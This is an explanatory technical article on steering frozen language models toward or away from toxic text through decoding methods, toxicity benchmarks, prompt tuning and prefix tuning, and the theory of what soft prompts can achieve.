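# Steering language models toward or away from toxic text with soft prompts, example sentences and adversarial decoding

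## How a language model chooses words and how toxicity is measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A separate procedure uses those probabilities to choose the words. Models trained on large collections of web text also learn its insults and stereotypes, and sometimes reproduce them. Steering a model toward or away from toxic text means making it produce such text more or less often. Developers usually want less of it, since the public reads what their products write. Researchers sometimes want more, because programs that detect hateful language need hateful sentences to learn from. For that purpose, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate roughly 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, about half toxic and half harmless.

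The obvious way to change a model's output is to train it further. Other methods use a *frozen model*, whose weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. They instead change a prompt made of learned numbers, a few example sentences, or the rule for picking the next word.

### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. "Windowsill" might become "window" and "sill". The model has a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens, and stores a list of numbers for each one, called its *embedding*. The model receives only these lists and does arithmetic on them, so it can also accept a list of numbers that doesn't belong to any token.

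At the other end comes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The result is never exactly zero, so even absurd continuations keep a sliver of probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

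$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose that, after the words "The cat slept on the", a language model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.40, "warm" 0.25, "bed" 0.15, "old" 0.10 and "roof" 0.06. The remaining 0.04 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

### Decoding: from probabilities to text

*Decoding* is the procedure that picks tokens from these probabilities. The simplest version draws each token at random according to its probability, so "sofa" comes up 40% of the time. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that this gives incoherent text, and they blamed the long tail of unlikely tokens, whose small probabilities add up. If the tail holds 4% of the probability at every step, a 20-token continuation has a 56% chance of including at least one tail token, and the model then has to continue from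 it.

*Top-k sampling* keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. With *k* = 3, the next token in the cat example can be "sofa", "warm" or "bed". Their probabilities add up to 0.80, so the procedure divides each by 0.80 and draws one of the three tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19.

*Nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the set is "sofa", "warm", "bed" and "old", whose probabilities total 0.90. After "The cat slept on the window", the token "sill" might have a probability of 0.95. Nucleus sampling then keeps only "sill", while top-3 sampling also keeps two much less likely tokens. Either method can also use a *temperature*, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

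*Beam search* looks for a whole sequence with high probability, without random sampling, and keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step. With a beam of two, the candidates after one step are "sofa" (0.40) and "warm" (0.25), and the procedure extends both. Suppose a full stop follows "sofa" with probability 0.45, "stove" follows "warm" with probability 0.80, and every other extension is less likely. Then "sofa." scores 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 and "warm stove" scores 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. "Warm stove" ranks first, although a procedure that kept only the most likely token at each step would have chosen "sofa" first. In practice, programs add logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking. A decoder can also add another term to the sum, such as a score for toxicity. ALICE, the decoder that Hartvigsen and colleagues built, does this.

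However, text can be highly probable and still be bad prose. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Fluency is usually measured by *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. It equals *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. The perplexity of "warm stove" is 2.24, slightly higher than that of an even choice between two tokens. A jump in perplexity after steering is a sign of damaged text, but a very low value can mean that the text is stuck in a repetitive loop. Holtzman and colleagues argue that the target should be the perplexity of human writing, not the lowest possible value.

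### Two places to steer a frozen model

One way to steer a model is through its input. A *hard prompt* is ordinary text. For example, "On a freezing night, the cat slept on the" would probably raise the chance of "warm". Example sentences placed before the input also count as a hard prompt. A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of embeddings learned through *prompt tuning*, and these need not match any real words.

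The other place to steer the model is decoding, where the program leaves the input unchanged and adjusts the probabilities before it picks a word. It could double the probability of "warm" and rescale the rest, or rule out "roof" altogether. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also covers methods that act between the input and decoding, by shifting the activations in the model's hidden layers. This can be done without changing the weights.

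The input and the decoding step are separate, so a researcher can use both at once to steer a model, even in opposite directions. In ALICE, the prompt makes toxic text likely while a classifier's score shifts the choice of tokens toward harmless text, or the reverse.

### What counts as toxic

Most of this research borrows its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that people would probably leave the conversation. This definition covers a good deal of plain swearing and is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity.

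*Implicit toxicity* is demeaning text that contains no slurs or profanity. It can sound friendly, as when a sentence praises a group's talent for sport but implies the group has no others. In ToxiGen, 98.2% of the statements contain no explicit language, according to a word-list check.

A *toxicity classifier* is a separate model that scores a piece of text, usually between 0 and 1. Its makers train it on comments that people have labelled. Researchers commonly call a text toxic when Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, scores it at 0.5 or more. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample that was half toxic, which no real body of text resembles, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic. Classifiers also make systematic errors, such as missing implicit hate. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement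 and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day.

### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each of four bands of Perspective score so that toxic sentences, which are rare online, would be well represented. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, using nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9, and Perspective scored the continuations.

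Two numbers sum up the scores. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. An invented example with four prompts and only five continuations each shows how they work:

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
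|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | no |
| B | 0.05, 0.08, 0.62, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.62 | yes |
| C | 0.03, 0.20, 0.06, 0.45, 0.09 | 0.45 | no |
| D | 0.07, 0.55, 0.12, 0.71, 0.04 | 0.71 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.10 + 0.62 + 0.45 + 0.71) / 4 = 0.47. Toxicity probability is 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Only 3 of the 20 continuations are toxic, a share of 0.15. The first two measures are higher because they depend on the most toxic continuation for each prompt, and they rise as the number of continuations increases. Without a prompt, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100. Results from tests with different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable.

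In 2020, toxicity probability was strikingly high even on harmless prompts: 0.60 for GPT-1, 0.48 for GPT-2, 0.50 for GPT-3, 0.50 for CTRL (a model that takes a code for the kind of text wanted) and 0.44 for CTRL with its Wikipedia code. On toxic prompts, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.90.

A figure near 0.5 does not mean that half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic. If each continuation had the same independent chance *q* of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be

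$$1-(1-q)^{25}$$

and a *q* of just 2.6% would be enough to produce GPT-2's 0.48. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, later measured the single-try rate for the smallest GPT-2 on a subset of the prompts and got 4.2%. The formula would turn 4.2% into 0.66, well above 0.48. Part of the gap may come from their choice of prompts and from changes to Perspective since 2020, but an uneven spread of risk would also produce it, since a few bad prompts can account for many of the toxic continuations. Gehman and colleagues did find such prompts: 1,225 of them drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from every one of the five models. Many were toxic themselves. Others were innocent on their face but ended inside an open quotation or partway through a stock phrase.

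The 2020 figures are history in two respects. Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, and when Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Scores from different years don't belong side by side. The models have changed as well. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave harmless prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and reported 20.3% for the plain version and 2.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. (They describe their percentage as an average toxicity score, so it is not the 2020 metric.)

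Further training can undo some of that gain. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,200 toxic prompts from the same test and found that average toxicity rose from 17.7% in instruction-trained models to 41.9% in models further trained on written-out reasoning.

### Attribute, content and guarantee

Making a text less toxic is *attribute control*. Toxicity, like mood or style, is a property of the whole text, and people can disagree about it. Making a text mention a particular group is *content control*, which a reader can usually check by looking for the words. (The literature often calls content control "hard" and attribute control "soft", but these terms are unrelated to hard and soft prompts.) A method can succeed at one and fail at the other. Hartvigsen and colleagues tried to control both the toxicity of GPT-3's output and the group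 it mentioned. When people checked the output, it generally mentioned the group in the prompt, but not always, probably because GPT-3 conflated groups or mentioned several.

Controlling which words a text contains can sometimes also control an attribute such as its topic. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) notes that a text required to contain words about a topic will arguably revolve around that topic. This works less well for toxicity, because implicit toxicity has no marker words to require or forbid.

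Either kind of control can be held to a stricter standard, a *guarantee*. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this as requiring every text that the system can produce with a probability above zero to satisfy the constraint, so making violations rare is not enough. If a prompt lowers the probability of "stove" to one in ten thousand, the word will still appear about a hundred times in a million runs. Deleting the token at every step does rule it out. Top-k and nucleus sampling also delete tokens, but they choose which ones to drop based on the ranking at that step, so they don't permanently exclude any particular word.

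Gehman and colleagues set GPT-2's probability of choosing any word on a list of slurs and profanity to zero, so the model could not produce those words. On harmless prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.43.

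## Prompt tuning: learning a prompt made of numbers

Prompt tuning places a soft prompt in front of the input, so it acts earlier than a ban on slurs, which applies when the program picks a token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced prompt tuning at Google in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021).

A prompt made of numbers is easier to improve than one made of words. Someone editing a hard prompt can swap "brief" for "short", but there is nothing halfway between the two words, so they have to search by trial and error. An embedding can change by a tiny amount, and calculus gives the direction of change that helps.

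### How the training works

Lester and colleagues used T5, a family of Google models in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. They turned every task into text. For a yes/no question about a passage, the input *X* is the passage plus the question, and the desired output *Y* is the word "True" or "False". Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model looks up the embedding of each of the *n* input tokens. This gives a table of numbers, $X_e$, with *n* rows and *e* columns, where *e* is the length of one embedding.
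2. The program places a second table, $P_e$, on top of it. This is the soft prompt, with *p* rows and *e* columns. The model processes the combined table of *p* + *n* rows like any other input.
3. The model assigns a probability to the desired output *Y*. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is low when the right answer is likely.
4. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network and computes, for each number in $P_e$, how the loss would change if that number went up slightly. The program then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

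In symbols, with θ for the frozen weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps:

$$L(P_e)=-\log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(Y\mid[P_e;X_e]),\qquad P_e\leftarrow P_e-\eta\,\nabla_{P_e}L$$

In practice, an optimiser rescales the steps. Suppose a passage describes what herons eat and the question is whether they eat fish. If the model at first gives "True" a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. If later updates raise the probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51. The updates don't change the weights θ.

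A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model. In T5-XXL, the largest T5, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a 5-token prompt has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. The model has about 11 billion weights, roughly 540,000 for every number in the prompt. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 tokens, or 409,600 numbers. A full copy of T5-XXL takes up 42 GiB, while a 100-token prompt stored at the same precision takes up about 1.6 MB. An operator can therefore keep one model in memory and give each request its own prompt, even when the requests in a batch belong to different tasks.

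Prompt tuning reduces the work of training less than these figures suggest. The optimiser needs less memory because it stores nothing for the frozen weights. But the backward calculation must still pass through the whole model to reach the prompt, and the extra tokens lengthen every input, both during training and afterwards. In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) compared methods that train only a small set of numbers, and listed the large amount of computation prompt tuning requires among their unexpected findings.

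### Results by model size

Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for up to 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.3, which is 300 times the rate they used for tuning the whole model. They tested the prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, with a separate prompt for each task. They chose the best stopping point using the same development data they reported scores on, which probably made the scores slightly too high.

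The five T5 models ranged from 77 million to 11 billion weights. In the smaller ones, tuning the whole model worked clearly better than tuning a prompt. The gap shrank as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights prompt tuning matched even a model whose weights had been adjusted on all eight tasks together. *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores over six SuperGLUE tasks for two of the smaller sizes. On T5-Base (220 million weights), prompt tuning scored 72.1 and full tuning scored 77.9. On T5-Large (770 million), prompt tuning scored 78.2 and full tuning scored 83.6.

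Lester and colleagues also compared soft prompts with written ones. A prompt-tuned T5-Large beat GPT-3, which had over 220 times as many weights and worked from a few written examples. The comparison was uneven because the soft prompt was trained on the full training set. But being able to learn from that much data is one of the method's advantages, since the data doesn't have to fit into the model's input. T5 was no better than GPT-3 at following written prompts, and when given GPT-3's prompts, it did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size.

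These tests all have right answers, and they measured task accuracy rather than toxicity or open-ended writing. On a true-or-false question, a prompt only has to make one of two known options more likely, whereas a prompt against toxic text has to keep working over every token of a continuation that has no single correct version. Researchers have since trained soft prompts on toxic and harmless sentences, but the SuperGLUE results alone don't show that this works. The scores also come from T5 and GPT-3, which are both long out of date.

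### Prompt length, starting values and the model's habits

Lester and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, including prompt length, for which they tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 tokens. Most models needed more than one token to do well, though T5-XXL did well with just one. Going beyond 20 tokens brought only small gains, and going past 100 seemed to hurt the larger models slightly.

The numbers in a soft prompt can start as random numbers, the embeddings of common words, or the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "True" and "False". Starting from the answers worked best, and starting from random numbers worked worst. Again, the differences were large in small models and disappeared in XXL.

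One failure of prompt tuning came from T5's original training, which cuts pieces out of a sentence, leaves a numbered marker in each gap, and has the model write out the missing pieces with markers between them. From "The cat slept on the warm stove", it might remove "slept" and "warm". The model learns to begin every output with a marker, which no ordinary sentence does. Tuning all the weights easily breaks this habit, but a soft prompt can't change the weights that produce it. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on simply continuing text before freezing it. This took a tenth as many steps as the original training, but they had to do it only once for each model.

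Without the extra training, the smallest T5 did better than the next three sizes up. On many tasks, these mid-sized models scored zero because they never learned to produce a valid answer, and instead copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Three runs at each size gave similar results, so bad luck doesn't explain the failures. Only the smallest and the largest model worked well. Steering with a soft prompt can therefore fail completely when the frozen model strongly tends to do something else, and a somewhat bigger model isn't always a safer choice.

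### Unfamiliar data and voting prompts

A method that adjusts fewer numbers has less room to memorise the quirks of its training data. Lester and colleagues therefore expected soft prompts to hold up better on unfamiliar text. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested on six other question sets without further training. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, up to 100:

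| Test set | Source of the text | Whole model tuned | Prompt tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

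The gain on TextbookQA is large and well outside the variation between runs. Prompt tuning is ahead by 2.0 points on average over the six unfamiliar sets, but behind by 0.1 when TextbookQA is excluded. A second test, on recognising paraphrases, also gave mixed results. Prompts trained on questions from Quora reached 76.3% accuracy on news sentences, against 73.1% for full tuning, but the two methods were about even in the other direction. Together, these results give some, but limited, evidence that prompt tuning transfers better than full tuning.

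Because prompts are small, combining several of them also takes little extra storage. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts per task on the same frozen T5-XXL and took a majority vote of the outputs. On SuperGLUE, the five prompts averaged 90.5, the best individual prompts scored 91.0, and the majority vote scored 91.3. Five separately tuned models would need 42 GiB of storage each, but the five prompts share one model, which processes five copies of the input in a single batch, each with a different prompt in front.

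### Prefix tuning: learned vectors at every layer

A few months before prompt tuning appeared, Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had described a more powerful relative. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers at every position into new ones. In prompt tuning, the learned numbers enter only at the bottom, and the frozen layers compute everything above them. In *prefix tuning*, learned vectors stand at the prompt's positions in every layer. If $h_i$ is the full set of layer values at position *i* and $z_i$ is the token there, then

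$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{at a prefix position}\\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,\,h_{<i}) & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, φ stands for the frozen weights and θ for the learned ones. Text tokens come after the prefix and use its values in each layer.

Training these vectors directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller table and a large neural network that turned it into the prefix. After training, they kept only the prefix. Lester and colleagues didn't need such a network for prompt tuning.

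Unlike the SuperGLUE tests, Li and Liang's experiments required models to write whole sentences. In one, GPT-2 Medium turned tables of facts about restaurants into short descriptions. Li and Liang scored these with BLEU, which measures overlap with descriptions written by people. Prefix tuning reached 69.7 with about 250,000 learned numbers, and full tuning reached 68.2. On summarising news articles, prefix tuning scored slightly below full tuning.

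Li and Liang also tried learning only the embeddings at the bottom, which is close to prompt tuning. The restaurant score dropped from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten learned embeddings, 61.9 with twenty and 48.1 with one. This is the closest of these early experiments to a test of prompt tuning on writing, and the result is discouraging. But it is weak evidence about large models, because GPT-2 Medium has only 345 million weights and prompt tuning also did poorly in T5 at that size. The task was also narrow, since the description had to contain what was in the table.

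### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

A reviewer can see that a hard prompt asks for insults, but a soft prompt is a table of numbers. The obvious way to interpret it is to find the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are nearest to each row. Lester and colleagues did this and found tight groups of related words. One learned embedding had "entirely", "completely" and "totally" among its five nearest neighbours. Random vectors produced no such groups. The possible answers to a task were often among the neighbours, even when the prompt had started from random numbers. About a fifth of the yes/no questions in BoolQ concern nature or science, and prompts for it were often near words like "science" and "technology". But the words made no sense as an instruction when read in order.

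*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest tokens gives gibberish and loses the whole gain in performance. To test whether a prompt could be both readable and effective, the researchers used a search program to find five-word prompts that help a small GPT-2 model judge film reviews. The best prompt, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", reached 81% accuracy. Adding a reward for low perplexity, as a stand-in for readability, cut accuracy to 71%, and the prompts still had nothing to do with films. With 15-word prompts, the same reward produced strings of repeated words. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, a familiar weakness of the measure, so the experiment mainly shows how easily a program can lower perplexity without making prompts readable.

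Their test of actual soft prompts is even weaker. On BoolQ, a small T5 scored 38% without a prompt and 62% with one. In BoolQ's validation data, 38% of the correct answers are "no" and 62% are "yes", so the prompt may just have moved the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes".

A newer approach trains a second model to translate soft prompts into text. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) generated 5,500 small classification tasks, trained a 20-token soft prompt for each, and then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to turn each prompt's embeddings into a list of the task's categories. For a task that sorted sentences by musical instrument, the translator correctly listed piano, violin, guitar, flute and drum, but also listed harp, cello and banjo. On new tasks, it named 80% of the right categories on average. They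 trained another translator on more varied tasks. When its descriptions were used as ordinary prompts, they kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

So soft prompts do contain readable information about their task. However, nobody knows the true meaning of a soft prompt, so Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator using the task description as the correct translation. The translator therefore learns to recognise what task a prompt was for. If the prompt also learned a prejudice from its training data, nothing in the translator's training would lead it to include that in the translation.

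A verbal description of a soft prompt can also work well for reasons that have little to do with the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studies models that find objects in images. A written prompt distilled using a soft prompt reached an average precision of 12.5, matching the best dedicated prompt-search method. The same procedure without the soft prompt reached 12.2. Adding the soft prompt helped on ten of the twenty datasets and hurt on the other ten. For now, the reliable way to find out what a soft prompt does is to run the model with it and examine the output.

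### Is training more stable now?

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) describes prompt tuning as slow to converge and sensitive to its starting values and learning rate. The best prompt length also varies from task to task, and finding it takes repeated training runs. Liu and colleagues found that, with this search included, prompt tuning on T5-Base took almost nine times as long as their own method, which needs no search.

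Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, treated the embeddings in a soft prompt as a cloud of points and tracked its shape during training on school mathematics problems. Loops in the cloud tended to disappear as accuracy rose, but longer training could have caused both changes. When they added a term to the loss that favours simpler shapes, training became faster and the results more accurate, which is better evidence that shape matters.

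Other variants change the prompt itself. XPrompt deletes the learned tokens that contribute nothing or do harm, then retrains the rest. SMoP keeps several short prompts and picks one for each input. Like prefix tuning, P-Tuning v2 puts learned prompts in every layer. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on T5-Large, P-Tuning v2 scored 83.8, about the same as full tuning (83.6) and well above plain prompt tuning (78.2).

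Liu and colleagues noticed that the tokens of ordinary soft prompts exchange information mostly with each other rather than with the text. Their own method uses a single learned vector per layer and adds it to an average of the input's embeddings, so the prompt differs from one text to the next. It scored 84.0. A prompt aimed at toxicity would presumably need to vary with the text, because a harmless opening and a hostile one need different amounts of correction.

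### Is prompt tuning still competitive?

Plain prompt tuning does badly on recent small models. Liu and colleagues report an average of 59.1 on the six SuperGLUE tasks for Llama 3.2 1B and 58.7 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. On BoolQ, the models scored 61.0% and 61.4%, slightly below the roughly 62% they would have scored by answering "yes" to every question. Liu and colleagues don't give full-tuning results for these two models, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness comes from the method and how much from the models. But their one-vector method reached 77.3% on BoolQ with the same Llama model, so that model can do better than it did with plain prompt tuning.

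Prefix tuning has also lost ground to its main rival, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weight matrices and so changes what the layers compute. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each method a single training example per category and compared their accuracy on three tasks. With Llama 2 7B Chat, prefix tuning scored 5.6% against LoRA's 36.2% at recognising emotions, and 21.3% against 67.4% on a set of reasoning tasks. The gaps were smaller with Qwen2.5 3B, at 21.2% against 26.8% for emotions and 52.0% against 61.4% for reasoning.

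Their explanation concerns *attention*, the operation through which each position in a layer gathers information from the others. Every position receives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The prefix and the text therefore compete for shares of a fixed total. If *o* is what a token would gather from the text alone, *b* is what it gathers from the prefix, and α is the prefix's share, then the result is

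$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,b$$

If every position gets the same weight, a prefix of 32 vectors gets 25% of the total in front of 96 text tokens (32/128), but only 1% in front of 3,168. A trained prefix can attract more than an equal share, so these figures only illustrate how its share tends to shrink as the text grows. A longer prefix gets a larger share but risks leaving too little weight for the text. Wang and colleagues remove the learned part from this competition for weight and add it to the result separately. With Llama 2, this raised accuracy on emotions to 45.2%, above LoRA.

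The tokens of a soft prompt compete for attention in the same way, so the prompt's share may shrink as the model's own output lengthens the input. This could matter for steering, but text already written in the intended manner also encourages more of the same. These classification tests can't show which effect is stronger.

The best recent result for prompt tuning involves toxicity, although the models grade text instead of writing it. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) wanted small open models to rate shopping chatbots' replies as people would. They placed 32-token soft prompts in front of written grading instructions and trained the prompts on 9,615 replies that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They measured agreement between the models and people on a scale where 1 is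 perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

Soft prompts raised agreement with human raters in all 12 combinations of four models and three qualities. For toxicity, Qwen 3.5 0.8B went from −0.75 to 0.74. Much of that gain reflects how badly the models did with the short instructions alone. Qwen models mostly rated toxicity 1 or 2, at the toxic end of the scale, while people mostly gave 4 and 5. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the scale. Giving the 9-billion-weight Qwen the longer guidelines written for the human raters raised its agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. Soft prompts still did better than the longer guidelines, though Janusko and colleagues chose the better of two kinds of starting values based on the test results. The larger Qwen with soft prompts also agreed with people more closely than two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, which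 had only the short instructions.

Janusko and colleagues tested whether random numbers placed in front of the input would work without training. These untrained soft prompts sometimes improved a model's behavior, but trained ones beat them in nearly every case. The larger Qwen gave almost the same results in repeated runs, while the smallest Llama's results varied considerably. When they removed the written instructions and left only the learned tokens, the larger Qwen did as well as before, but Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.75 to 0.58 on toxicity.

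Janusko and colleagues also tested the toxicity prompts on 940 statements from ToxiGen, without further training. Agreement was 0.62 for the larger Qwen and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a good part of what the prompts had learned from polite shop conversations carried over to statements about minority groups. They didn't compare their prompts with LoRA.

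## What a soft prompt can and cannot make a frozen model do

When prompt tuning fails, either the training missed a good prompt or no good prompt exists. These two cases are hard to tell apart by experiment, so several groups have tried to prove what prompts can achieve. Some of their theorems seem to contradict each other, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the frozen model.

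### Some transformers can be steered to do almost anything

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, followed by a small network called an MLP that processes each position separately. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, treat a transformer with a prompt as a function that turns one list of embeddings into another. They consider every function *f* that is *Lipschitz*, which means that a small change in the input can't cause a disproportionately large change in the output:

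$$\|f(X)-f(X')\|\le L\,\|X-X'\|$$

Here *X* and *X'* are any two inputs and *L* is a fixed limit. They prove that for any *L* and any permitted average error, a single transformer with fixed weights can approximate every such function, given the right prompt for each.

The proof turns the prompt into a lookup table. It rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and gives each function its own prompt. It then constructs a transformer that identifies the function from the prompt and applies it. If the input and output are single numbers, each rounded to one of ten values, a ten-digit prompt can specify any function by listing the output for each input. With two numbers in and two out, the list has 100 entries of two digits each. With ten numbers in and ten out, it has 100 billion digits. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so this transformer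 could not be built in practice.

Later proofs use simpler models or shorter prompts. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof for prefix tuning that needs only one attention head (a single copy of the attention calculation, which real layers run many times in parallel). *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompts by changing part of the first layer in an eight-layer transformer. But the weights in these models, too, are chosen to make the proof work, and ordinary training may never produce them.

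Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoid that objection by using random weights. Their network has one attention layer and no training at all. Each vector in the prompt encodes an example, consisting of a point $x_i$ and the value $y_i$ that the function should have there. For a new input *x*, the network approximately computes a weighted average of the examples:

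$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Nearby examples get the most weight, and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Attention already computes weighted averages of this kind, so Hsu and Lai only have to solve a set of linear equations to find prompt vectors that give each example the right weight. The method works for almost every random choice of the model's parameters.

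The input is a single vector, though, and the required prompt length grows quickly with the number of independent directions in which inputs can vary. For Lipschitz functions, cutting the error bound to a tenth takes about 100 times as many prompt vectors when inputs vary in two directions, and about a million times as many when they vary in ten.

### What a prefix does to one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied layers whose weights are already fixed. In attention, position *i* gives each text token *j* a raw score $s_{ij}$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

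$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

Now add a prefix of one vector, with score $s_{i0}$. This adds a term to the denominator but leaves the numerators for the text tokens alone:

$$A'_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}=(1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

A prefix shrinks all the text's attention weights by the same factor, so it cannot change the ratios between them. If a position's weights are 0.6 on "cat", 0.3 on "slept" and 0.1 on "the", a prefix that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and "cat" still gets twice as much as "slept".

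Adding up the tokens' vectors with these weights gives the formula from the previous section, $o'_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,o_i+\alpha_i\,b$, where $o_i$ is the output without a prefix and *b* is the prefix's own vector. The prefix therefore pulls the output toward *b*, and the text affects only how strongly. With a longer prefix, *b* is a mix of several vectors, and the mix can depend on which token is gathering information. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mix hardly varied from one input to another.

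The same algebra explains why no soft prompt can make a single layer do some tasks. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct two two-token texts that end in the same token, $x_0$, but require different outputs there. In a simplified version with two-number vectors, suppose $x_0$ gathers (0, 0) from the first text and (0, 1) from the second, and that it would need to gather (1, 0) and (1, 1) to give the right outputs. Because $x_0$ is the same in both texts, any given prompt pulls both results toward the same point *b*. Moving (0, 0) to (1, 0) requires *b* to have a second coordinate of 0, while moving (0, 1) to (1, 1) requires it to be 1. No point satisfies both requirements, and adding tokens to the prompt only moves *b*, so no prompt of any length works.

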